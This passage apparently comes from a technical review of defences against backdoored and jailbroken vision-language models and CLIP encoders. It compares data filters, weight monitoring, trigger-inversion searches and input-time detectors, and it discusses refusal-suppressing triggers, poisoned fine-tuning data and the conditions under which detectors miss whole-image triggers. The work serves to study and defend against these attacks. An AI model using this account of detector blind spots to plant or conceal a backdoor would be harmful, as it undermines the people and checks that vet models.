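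Neither table includes activation clustering or the spectral signature test, because Huang and colleagues left out detectors that depend on class labels. Their conclusion that existing detectors fail on CLIP therefore rests on ABL, CD and SafeCLIP. That conclusion is overstated for ResNet-50, where CD scored above 0.95 against nine of the ten attacks. CD's main weakness is that it is unpredictable. Against the patch on ViT-B/16 it scored 0.084, meaning it ranked the poisoned pictures as the least suspicious. Reversing the ranking would have worked well, but a defender without labels could not have known to do so.

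The local methods did better on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16. Some of the ViT backdoors barely worked (the warping trigger succeeded 12% of the time), so they would be expected to leave only a weak trace. But the patch succeeded 99.8% of the time, and to catch 95% of its poisoned pictures, SLOF would still have flagged 23% of the clean ones, compared with 6% for the plain distance d_k. The correction for dimension made little difference on ResNet-50 and often lowered the AUROC on ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on what remains.

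The local methods get worse as the poisoning rate rises, while the two classic tests usually improve. With the patch on ResNet-50, SLOF's AUROC stayed above 0.99 up to a poisoning rate of 5%, then dropped to 0.63 at 10%. At 10%, a batch holds about 205 poisoned images, enough for a poisoned image's nearest neighbours to be other poisoned images. Increasing k, the number of neighbours, from 16 to 256 brought the AUROC back to 0.9999.

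### Cleaning CC3M, and an accidental trigger

Scoring all of CC3M took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for CD. The 15 minutes do not include training the CLIP model that supplies the vectors, which took roughly 100 processor-hours.

When poison is this rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can flag far more clean pictures than poisoned ones. For the patch on ResNet-50, SLOF caught 95% of the poison at a false positive rate of 0.25%. At those rates, it would flag nearly 6,000 of 2.3 million examples, of which only about 220 would be poisoned. With this much data, a defender can discard everything suspicious. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of examples with the highest DAO scores and trained again from scratch. Attack success fell from between 67% and 100% to below 1% for seven of nine attacks. It was still 9.6% for the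 colour filter and 15% for the three triggers with several targets. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

They also ranked the original CC3M, with no poison added, and checked the highest-scoring images by hand. Many were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the original captions. Others were very similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These 798 pictures made up about 0.03% of the dataset, and as far as anyone knows, nobody planted them.

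To test whether CLIP had learned the cake as a trigger, the researchers started with one of the cake pictures and optimised it into an overlay that would make any picture match this caption. Added to unrelated photographs, the overlay succeeded 92% of the time on their own model and 99% of the time on a public OpenCLIP model, which other developers had trained on a larger dataset. The same search for "a photo of great white shark" produced overlays that succeeded 45% and 13% of the time, respectively. The shark searches started from random pixels, which may explain part of the gap.

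The CLIP attacks change what a picture appears to show, whereas a refusal backdoor suppresses refusals, which CLIP doesn't produce. A defender could compute SLOF on a VLM's activations instead, but answered harmful requests might not lie far enough from ordinary examples there for SLOF to detect them.

### Gradients of single examples in text models

A fine-tuning set is much smaller than a web collection, so a defender can use more computation on each example. The defender can, for instance, compute each example's gradient, which shows how training on that example alone would change the model's weights. The gradient depends on both the input and the response, and computing it requires no class label.

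Wu and colleagues, whose tests of CUBE found many false alarms, used this idea in a filter called GraCeFul. It computes the gradient of the output layer for each example, compresses it with a frequency transform and principal component analysis, and groups similar examples by hierarchical clustering. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *GradSentry* that clustering needs plenty of data and can fail when poisoned examples are very rare or form the majority. Their filter instead scores each gradient separately.

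The output layer is a matrix that turns the activation h at each position into scores for the next token. For one example, its gradient is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where pₜ is the list of probabilities that the model gives for token t, and eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. GradSentry keeps one eighth of the rows and columns of G and computes its 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. These measure how strongly the gradient acts along separate directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares qⱼ, and the score is their normalised entropy:

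H = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ / log 16

The score is 0 if the gradient has a single direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Two equal directions give 0.25. GradSentry plots the distribution of scores, looks for a valley between a low and a high peak, and flags examples that score above the valley. If it finds no clear valley, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues tested the filters on Llama-2-7B. Like Wu and colleagues, they used question-answering data in which a trigger adds a malicious link to the correct answer. The table shows the range of results across four kinds of trigger when 10% of the data was poisoned.

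| Dataset | GradSentry, poison found | F1 | GraCeFul, poison found | F1 | CUBE, poison found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 0.70–0.73 | 89–90% | 0.94–0.95 | 100% | 0.49–0.53 |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | over 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.37–0.40 |
| CoQA | 100% | over 0.99 | 99–100% | over 0.99 | 98–100% | 0.31–0.50 |
| NQ | 100% | 0.97–0.98 | 98–100% | over 0.99 | 100% | 0.35–0.71 |

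At this rate, GraCeFul is at least as good a choice as GradSentry. It missed about a tenth of the poison in WebQA, but the model trained on the remaining data never produced the link. GradSentry is better at other rates. It found all the poison at every rate from 1% to 90%, and its F1 averaged 0.82 at rates up to 5%. Both clustering methods had an F1 of 0.5 or less when poison made up most of the data. On data without poison, GradSentry removed 2.8% of the examples on average, compared with 21% for GraCeFul and 27% for CUBE. GraCeFul discarded almost half of the clean WebQA data.

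Zhao and colleagues say the entropy is high because a poisoned example has to teach the model both the right answer and the association between trigger and response. A simpler explanation may be that poisoned answers are longer. Each token adds one term to G, and if training counts only the answer's tokens, as is usual in fine-tuning, G has at most as many non-zero singular values as the answer has tokens. Six values score highest when they are equal, at log 6 / log 16 = 0.65, so an answer of six tokens or fewer can't exceed the threshold of 0.7, whatever it contains. Answers in these datasets tend to be very short, and the malicious link adds roughly ten tokens.

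If the result depends largely on length, the filter would be of little use against a refusal backdoor. A compliant answer to a harmful request and a harmless recipe may both be several hundred tokens long, and a refusal is often a full paragraph. The poisoned answers in these tests also shared the same added phrase, which should make their gradients similar and easier for GraCeFul to group. Compliant answers to different harmful requests might share only an opening such as "Sure, here is". Running both filters on long answers of many kinds would show how much their success depends on answer length.

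### What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

For a company that has only a finished model, Zhong and Raghunathan designed a method called WeightWatch. It needs the model's weights and those of the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. For a weight matrix W in each layer, the method computes the difference and breaks it down into directions:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Fine-tuning changes the layer's output for an incoming activation a by ΔW·a. Most of this change tends to lie along the output directions uᵢ with the largest σᵢ, so these directions should reflect the main behaviours that fine-tuning added. WeightWatch takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers.

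While the model is in use, WeightWatch measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and every direction, and records each direction's lowest and highest values so far. An input that falls outside the range on any direction raises an alarm, and the range then widens to include it. The false positive rate falls with more traffic. If all n inputs so far are ordinary, the latest is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it sets a new minimum or maximum on a given direction with probability 2/n. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, this bound would drop to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

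Of the published tests in this section, Zhong and Raghunathan's case study comes closest to detecting an image that suppresses refusals, although its trigger is text. It uses the language model described earlier, which refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger phrase. An attacker had planted this backdoor by poisoning the model's reinforcement learning from human feedback. Principal component analysis missed the triggered requests when they were rare. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite results from the AxBench benchmark, where the same analysis had an F1 of 0.695 when half of the examples contained the target concept and 0.038 when 1% did.

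They also tried probes that need no triggered examples. Each probe uses the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting instructions as a direction. One pair told the model to say cheerful words or ugly curse words, and another asked for something it usually outputs or something it usually doesn't. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they could not cleanly separate requests with and without the trigger. This is a problem for any detector of refusal-suppressing images that only measures how harmful a request appears from the model's activations, because the request can be equally harmful with and without the trigger.

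The weights gave a much clearer signal. One direction, from the attention output of an early layer, separated triggered requests from all others, whether or not the request was harmful. Without triggered requests, no one could have known which direction to look at, so the full method monitors all of them. It caught every triggered request to this model, with a false positive rate below 2%. At a 2% false positive rate, a detector that measured only how far fine-tuning had moved the activations caught 20% of triggered requests, and BEAT, which needs no access to the model's internals, caught 8%.

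In eight of nine combinations of trigger and training method, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with under 1% false alarms. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary traffic used to set the ranges. An image trigger that resembled common uploads, such as a company logo, might cause the same problem.

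These detection rates apply to a trigger's first appearance. Because the range widens after each alarm, the same trigger might pass the next time unless someone investigates the first alarm. The method might also miss a trigger that is already in the traffic used to set the ranges, although an auditor can look through the most extreme inputs along each direction. If no input contains the trigger, the method can't find the backdoor.

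In a VLM, the backdoor may be in the image encoder or the language model, as *BackdoorVLM* showed, so a defender would have to monitor every fine-tuned part. The backdoor also has to be prominent enough to appear among the top directions. When Zhong and Raghunathan labelled the directions of OLMo, a language model with public training data, they found none about politics, although 1.7% to 3.7% of its fine-tuning data was political. A backdoor changes behaviour sharply, so it may stand out more than the political data did, but a VLM's fine-tuning also teaches many other things, which could keep the backdoor out of the top directions.

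### Attention in complete VLMs

In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a data filter on complete VLMs. The filter, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), relies on the model's attention. When LLaVA-1.5 answered a question about a clean picture, its attention covered the parts relevant to the question. When the picture contained the trigger, a small black square, attention in some layers concentrated on the square.

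The defender first fine-tunes the VLM on the untrusted data. For each training example, BYE then records how the position that produces the first word of the answer divides its attention among the image's T visual tokens. If token t gets the share Aₜ, the entropy at that layer is

H = −Σₜ Aₜ log Aₜ

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of log 576, or about 6.4. Suppose a trigger covers four tokens and receives half of the attention, while the other 572 share the rest equally. The entropy is then about 4.6.

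BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies at each layer, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. It keeps only the layers where the curves are well apart, with

|μ₁ − μ₂| / √(s₁² + s₂²) ≥ 2

It then averages each example's entropy over these layers, fits two curves again and removes the examples in the lower group. On one dataset, using every layer instead of only these would have cut precision from 99% to 48%, while a threshold of 3 for selecting layers would have left no layers and found no poison. Rong and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew which examples were poisoned.

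Their main tests used two VLMs and four datasets: science questions, diagrams, photo captions and satellite pictures. In each dataset, 10% of the examples were poisoned, and all the poisoned examples had the same answer, such as "Backdoor Attack!". The table gives percentages.

| Model and dataset | Poison found | Precision | Attack success, no defence | After ZIP | After BYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
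| LLaVA-1.5, science | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 66.5 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, diagrams | 86.4 | 99.9 | 87.9 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 80.3 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, satellite | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| InternVL2.5, science | 97.9 | 92.4 | 97.1 | 73.5 | 9.0 |
| InternVL2.5, diagrams | 91.0 | 98.9 | 92.1 | 75.8 | 6.9 |
| InternVL2.5, captions | 82.0 | 95.7 | 76.6 | 34.0 | 12.4 |
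| InternVL2.5, satellite | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 10.3 | 7.2 |

BYE's precision is far better than CUBE's was on text models, and it leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged. But BYE was compared with only two baselines, and the comparison is not very demanding. One baseline, ZIP, cleans each picture when the model is used and does not filter training data. The other removed a random 20% of the examples, which left attack success between 76% and 99.7%. The experiment did not include activation clustering or the spectral signature test, so it does not show whether attention is a better signal than activations.

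On the science questions, the filter also found most of the poisoned examples with some harder triggers. With a checkerboard patch, it found 96% of them, but precision fell to 80%. With several patches spread across the picture, it found 89% with 79% precision, and the attack success rate after retraining was 1.2%.

All these triggers are patches, and BYE depends on attention concentrating on a small part of the image. In *BackdoorVLM*'s main jailbreak tests, the image triggers that worked best were a faint overlay and a whole photograph. Both fill the frame, so attention may not concentrate in one place, and the entropy of the poisoned examples could look normal.

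A model that has learned to write "Backdoor Attack!" can ignore everything except the black square, but a model that complies with a harmful request must still process the request to produce a relevant reply. Some ordinary questions could also cause false alarms, since a model asked for the number on a distant bus should concentrate on a few visual tokens.

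## Searching a trained model for a trigger

A company that has only a finished VLM can monitor it with WeightWatch, but that method raises an alarm only once someone has submitted the trigger. The company can use trigger inversion before then, by searching for a pattern that would act as a trigger. An unusually easy search is a sign that an attacker planted a backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to search image classifiers for triggers. Suppose someone has trained a road-sign network to read any sign with a certain sticker as "speed limit". Covering a few pixels is then enough to move every image into that class. Moving every image into "yield" should take a much larger change, because nobody trained the network to make that mistake.

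The search describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives each pixel's colour, and a mask m, which gives each pixel's opacity from 0 to 1. Adding the trigger to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class y, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following sum over a set of clean images:

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the network, and ℓ is large when the network does not classify an image as y. The term ‖m‖₁ measures the trigger's size by adding up the mask's values. The search adjusts λ, the weight on size, so that the network classifies more than 99% of the images as y.

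This gives one trigger size per class. To decide whether one of them is abnormally small, the defender takes the median size, computes each size's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). The outlier index is

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the trigger sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2.

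As an illustration, take seven classes with invented sizes. The median size is 68 and the MAD is 5, so the denominator is 7.4.

| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 20 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 70 | 73 | 77 |
| Distance from median | 48 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Index | 6.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Only class A is flagged. Measured with the ordinary standard deviation, class A would be only 2.3 standard deviations from the mean, because its own small size would inflate the standard deviation.

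Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and their clean versions. Every backdoored model had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The search also recovered triggers that were smaller than the planted ones but worked at least as well.

| Model | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
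| Road signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

The recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one in the first four models, but in the last two it appeared elsewhere and looked different. The attackers had designed those two triggers to excite particular neurons, and Wang, Yao and colleagues think this made the models respond to a wider range of patterns. A recovered trigger can therefore reveal a backdoor without showing what the attacker's image looks like.

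The method correctly identified the target class in all six models, but it also flagged 23 clean classes in the YouTube model and one in the model with the square trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that these classes really are easier to reach than the others, which a user would want to know. Flagging them is reasonable as a warning about weaknesses, but the results show that a small trigger can exist for a class that nobody attacked.

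Neural Cleanse needs clean images and full access to the network. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is for defenders without clean images, and reconstructs substitute training data from the model's confidence scores. It then trains one generator to produce triggers for every class and applies a similar outlier test to the trigger sizes. It made no errors on five backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. It still requires a list of classes and a confidence score for each one.

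### Encoders have no classes

A VLM's image encoder outputs vectors, so it has no list of classes to search. Building a classifier on top of the encoder doesn't solve this. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor that gave any image with the trigger almost the same vector as a photograph of the digit 1. When they trained a house-number classifier on this encoder, Neural Cleanse gave it an index of 2.18, just enough to expose the backdoor. Classifiers for road signs and everyday objects got 1.49 and 1.23, too low to expose it, because neither had a class for the digit.

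The DECREE method searches for the smallest trigger that makes an encoder produce similar embeddings for all images, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. It flags the encoder if this trigger takes up less than 10% of the image. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to random images raised their average similarity from 0.24 to 0.99, while the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder.

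Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 clean ones. They also trained an encoder to evade DECREE. The recovered trigger grew to 14% of the image, above the detection threshold, but the attack's success rate dropped from 99.9% to 69.9%.

DECREE works best on small patches, and Feng and colleagues report that it may miss triggers that spread across the whole image. Two of the triggers in *BackdoorVLM*, a faint overlay and a whole photograph, spread this way. The main jailbreak tests in *BackdoorVLM* also left the image encoder unchanged, so scanning the encoder would not have found a backdoor, whatever the trigger looked like.

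*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) handles triggers that cover the whole image by searching for a slight change to every pixel rather than for a patch. It scans CLIP models adapted to a classification task by training their prompts. With 1,000 unlabelled images, it detected 94% of the poisoned models but produced some false alarms. Its performance on triggers made of ordinary objects or scenes is unknown. It also needs a list of classes because it scores one class at a time.

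### Triggers that combine an image and a word

In a VLM, the trigger may also involve the text. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) studied backdoors in visual question answering models that activate only when the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. These models are simpler than current VLMs. An object detector represents the picture as 36 vectors, one per region, and a second network combines these vectors with the question to choose from a fixed list of answers.

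TIJO searches for the trigger word and a change to the region vectors at the same time, adding the same change to all 36 vectors. Searching for the patch in the pixels did not work, because the object detector often failed to select a region containing the patch or lost the information needed to improve it. TIJO repeats the joint search for each answer and keeps the lowest loss, a measure of how far the model is from always giving that answer. It then uses a small classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, to determine whether that loss is suspiciously low.

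The table gives the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

| Planted trigger | Search for word only | Search for image change only | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and plain patch | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and optimised patch | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

On the full set of combined triggers, the joint search had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for Neural Cleanse. A defender who suspects an image trigger in a VLM therefore can't safely ignore the text. The joint search loses little when the trigger is only in the image or only in the text, so it is a sensible default when the kind of trigger is unknown.

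### Searching for the target as well as the trigger

A defender may not have a list of possible answers. In *SEER*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024) search for the trigger and the attacker's target text together. They describe SEER as a detector for vision-language models, but they tested it on models like CLIP, which don't write replies. CLIP's image and text vectors share one space, so a search can move gradually through the possible targets instead of trying them one by one.

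SEER minimises

(1 − S) + λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖F − F₀‖₂

where F is the vector of the suspected target text and S is the average cosine similarity between F and images with the candidate trigger. The other terms keep the trigger small and stop F from straying too far from F₀, the average vector of a 49,152-word vocabulary. After each step, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to F. In one model with "airplane" as the target, "airplanes" jumped from rank 34,662 to first place after a single step.

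The final score is −ln(1 − S), and SEER flags a model if the score exceeds 3, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.95. In five settings, each with ten backdoored and ten clean models, SEER detected 46 of the 50 backdoored models, identified the correct target in 45, and flagged none of the clean ones. It also detected all ten models with a trigger blended across the whole image.

The margin was small, however. Zhu and colleagues report a score of 2.63 for clean models in one setting and 3.25 for backdoored models in another, or similarities of about 0.93 and 0.96. The search therefore came close to finding a trigger in clean models too. Although it raised no false alarms in 50 models, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

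### Recent searches in language models

Searching for a text trigger is harder than searching for an image trigger in one respect, because a search can change pixel values a little at a time but has to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier searches because none demonstrably recovered the real trigger and most needed models already known to be clean. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that its search recovered triggers far better than competing methods in Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models trained to classify text. Its lead was especially large for the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously". The competing methods recovered the single-token trigger "mb" in only some models.

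*BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a language model with reinforcement learning to propose triggers. But it identifies the attacker's target label by training a model on the poisoned data, and a company with only a finished model doesn't have that data.

All three works search only for text triggers, not images. The dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) has the same gap, because its detectors are for language models and its work on VLM backdoors introduces new attacks.

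### Compliance as the target

TIJO and SEER search for one particular reply. That won't work for a backdoor that suppresses refusals, because the model has to answer a request about phishing differently from one about explosives. The triggered replies are alike in that the model doesn't refuse, so a defender would have to search for an image that makes the model refuse less often across many harmful requests.

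The outlier test doesn't work if "refused" and "complied" are the only two classes. The median lies halfway between their trigger sizes, so both sizes are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, even if one trigger is a thousand times smaller than the other. A defender would need an outside standard for how small is too small, such as results from other models.

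If such a search succeeds, it produces an image that suppresses refusals, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Anyone who obtained the image could use it against the model, so the defender would have to restrict access to the results. A scan for misread road signs usually doesn't create this risk.

### Clean models also yield triggers

Finding a refusal-suppressing image this way doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because an optimised perturbation or an ordinary picture can also lower refusals in a clean model. The search for a trigger is much like the calculation an attacker uses to find an optimised perturbation, so it may find one even in a model with no planted trigger.

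Sur and colleagues found clean question-answering models in which the search reached a loss close to zero, and call these cases "natural trojans". They also tried to identify backdoored models by how often the recovered trigger changed the answer. For combined triggers, this method had an AUROC of only 0.53, because clean models also had triggers that changed their answers. Huang and colleagues found a similar case in CLIP models, an accidental birthday-cake trigger.

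Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found something similar in OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, which they treat as clean. Their method, AMDET, searches for a vector that makes the encoder ignore the other words in any sentence it is inserted into. When they used the vector AMDET found in the official encoder with an image generator, the generator produced nearly the same picture for every prompt.

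A defender can try to tell natural triggers from planted ones by measuring their size, comparing the model with a reference model, or testing whether the triggers work on other models.

There is fairly good evidence that trigger size can reveal patch backdoors in classifiers and encoders. Neural Cleanse separated all its backdoored models from the clean ones by size, and DECREE wrongly flagged only 2 of 111 clean encoders. Refusal backdoors are harder to detect this way because their triggers can cover the whole image. By Neural Cleanse's measure, an overlay with 20% opacity is as large as a solid patch covering a fifth of the image, which is twice DECREE's cut-off. A smaller pattern might set off the same backdoor, as in several of Wang, Yao and colleagues' models, but none of these studies tested this for refusals.

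The size of the change needed also depends on how firmly the model already refuses. In *BackdoorVLM*, the untouched LLaVA-1.5-7B answered far more harmful requests than the untouched Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A smaller change might therefore be enough to make LLaVA answer most of them, even without a backdoor. A threshold based on Qwen could then wrongly flag LLaVA as backdoored.

Comparing the suspect model with a trusted earlier version helps detect backdoors. AMDET searches for a vector that affects the suspect encoder in a way that it doesn't affect the trusted one. In one test, it caught 97% of the backdoored models with this comparison and none without it. This may be because, without the comparison, the search settles on weaknesses that both encoders share.

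Wang, Zhang and colleagues add a second check because they observed that the loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted trigger and a more irregular surface around a natural one. Making this check stricter raised precision from 63% to 78% but reduced the share of backdoors found from 100% to 90%. In the main experiment, overall F1 was 0.90 across 3,600 models, half of them backdoored. For CLIP, the reported precision and detection rate imply that AMDET still flagged about 13% of the clean models.

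That rate would be a serious problem for a company screening downloads. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models are backdoored. A detector that catches 92% of them and flags 13% of clean models would raise about 1,380 alarms, of which only 92 would be correct. An alarm would justify a closer look, but it would be weak evidence for accusing the developer.

For a VLM, the natural reference is the base model it was fine-tuned from. If the same search needs a much smaller image change to suppress refusals in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, the fine-tuning probably made the difference. This doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. A fairer comparison would fine-tune several copies of the base model on trusted data for the same task and search each of them. This would take more computation, and the defender would have to guess what the original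 training data looked like.

**Transfer to other models.** A planted trigger works because the model was trained to respond to it, so it should have little effect on unrelated models. If a recovered image suppresses refusals in several VLMs from different developers, a shared weakness is more likely than a planted trigger. The cake overlay gives some support for this, since it also worked on a CLIP model from other developers.

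If the image fails to transfer, the result is much harder to interpret, because an optimised perturbation can also be specific to one model. Models that share a base or training data may also share a planted trigger. None of the searches described here tests whether transfer can separate planted triggers from natural ones, so this idea has the weakest evidence of the three.

Comparing the model with cleanly fine-tuned copies of its base model seems the most promising of these checks, because it accounts for both the base model's weaknesses and the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. A failed search doesn't show that a model has no backdoor, since the search may have missed the trigger and some backdoors provably can't be found. If a search finds an image that suppresses refusals, the developer has a weakness to fix even if nobody planted it.

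## Checking each image when the model is used

An optimised perturbation leaves no trace in the training data or the weights, so a defender can look for it only in the query (the image and the text sent with it). Input-time detectors check each query when the model is used. In principle they can also catch planted triggers and ordinary pictures that lower refusals, because they don't depend on where an image's effect comes from.

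Published AUROCs for detectors are as high as 0.997. Most of these come from tests in which the attacks differed from the ordinary queries in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference the detector picked up.

### What a detector may be responding to

A detector could score well on a test set and still be unable to find a harmless-looking image that suppresses refusals. If the set pairs altered photographs with harmful requests and, for comparison, holiday photos with questions about the scenery, the detector could score perfectly by classifying the requests alone. If the attack images contain written instructions, it could also score well by detecting text.

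A paired control separates these explanations by swapping one half of the query at a time.

| | Benign image | Suspect image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Ordinary query | An alarm here comes from the image |
| Harmful request | An alarm here comes from the request | The attack |

If a detector flags a harmful request even when it comes with a benign image, it is filtering requests. If it flags the suspect image even with a harmless request, it is detecting something in the image, and could identify that image before anyone uses it for harm. If it flags only the suspect image and the harmful request together, it is responding to how the image changes the model's handling of that request. As in the behavioural test, the best benign image is the same photograph without the alteration.

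### Comparing answers to altered copies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, built an early detector on the idea that attacks are fragile. Blurring a perturbed image may destroy the perturbation's effect and change the model's answer completely, while blurring a holiday photograph should leave the answer much the same. For images, JailGuard works as follows:

1. Make eight altered copies of the image, each by rotating it, blurring it or reducing its range of colours.
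2. Send every copy to the model and turn the eight replies into vectors.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each reply and all eight, then divide each reply's similarities by their total. This gives reply i a distribution Qᵢ.
4. Compare the distributions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(Qᵢ‖Qⱼ) = Σₓ Qᵢ(x) log(Qᵢ(x)/Qⱼ(x)), which is 0 when they are identical.
5. Flag the query if any divergence reaches 0.025, or if all eight replies are refusals.

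Suppose there are only three replies. The first two have a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. The divergence between the first and third distributions is about 0.10, so JailGuard raises an alarm. If the third reply had a similarity of 0.9 to the other two, the divergence would be about 0.004 and the query would pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on the VLM MiniGPT-4 with 200 perturbed images, 200 images containing visible text and 600 benign queries. It caught 88% of the attacks with a precision of 74%, which implies a false positive rate of about 21%. They chose the alterations and the threshold using 70% of the same data, so the method may do worse on new queries.

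The benign queries came from the training data of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and the test did not pair them with the attacks. The rule about eight refusals adds to the uncertainty, because a plainly harmful request could trigger the rule whatever image is attached.

The assumption that attacks are fragile is also doubtful. *Seeing No Evil* reported perturbations that withstand common image transformations. An ordinary picture that lowers refusals because of what it shows would probably still do so after blurring. The model would then give eight similar, compliant replies, and JailGuard would let the query through. Each check requires eight full replies, although Zhang and colleagues found that four copies worked nearly as well.

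### Projecting onto one attack direction

A year later, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, replaced the repeated queries with one measurement inside the model. Their detector, NEARSIDE, needs pairs of queries that differ only in whether the image carries a perturbation. It records the last layer's activation at the last input position for both queries and averages the differences:

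d = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ,perturbed − aᵢ,original)

For a new query with activation a, the method computes the projection a · d/‖d‖ and flags the query if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average projection of all the training examples, perturbed and original.

To supply the pairs, Huang and colleagues built a dataset called RADAR from ordinary photographs in the public collection COCO. They ran each request with the original photograph and with a perturbed version, and kept the pair only if two automatic judges rated the reply to the original harmless and the reply to the perturbed version harmful. For each of the two VLMs, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, RADAR has 500 training pairs and three test sets of 500 pairs each.

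This is one half of the paired control. It rules out the simplest explanations because both queries contain the same request and nearly the same picture, so they differ only in the perturbation and its effect on the model. The table gives the share of queries that NEARSIDE flagged, with false positive rates calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Model | Source of requests | Perturbed photograph flagged | Original photograph flagged |
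|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HH-RLHF | 78.2% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA | Derogatory sentences | 88.4% | 0.4% |
| LLaVA | Harmful-Dataset | 43.0% | 1.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | HH-RLHF | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Derogatory sentences | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Harmful-Dataset | 100% | 0% |

The uneven results come partly from the threshold. Huang and colleagues note that a different threshold would have raised the 43.0% to 87.6%. The F1 they report for that threshold implies that false alarms would also have risen, from 1% to about 7%. They found it by looking at the test results, which a defender facing new requests can't do.

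JailGuard's accuracy on the same pairs was between 46% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 82.9% on its own test set. This is likely in part because harmful requests helped it on its own test set, whereas both queries in a RADAR pair contain the same request.

NEARSIDE took 0.14 seconds per query on LLaVA, about a fortieth of JailGuard's time, but it needs attack examples, preferably from the model it protects. When Huang and colleagues used 5,000 harmless queries to translate a direction between LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, accuracy was 64% to 75% on LLaVA and 78% to 97% on MiniGPT-4.

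RADAR's test sets leave out the other half of the control, a perturbed photograph with a harmless request, so they don't show whether NEARSIDE would detect the perturbation in that case. The selection of pairs also removed every perturbation that failed to produce a harmful answer, so the direction may partly represent that a harmful answer is coming, rather than that the image is perturbed. Such a direction would still help block attacks, but it might miss an image that only slightly lowers refusals.

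### Reading the refusal signal

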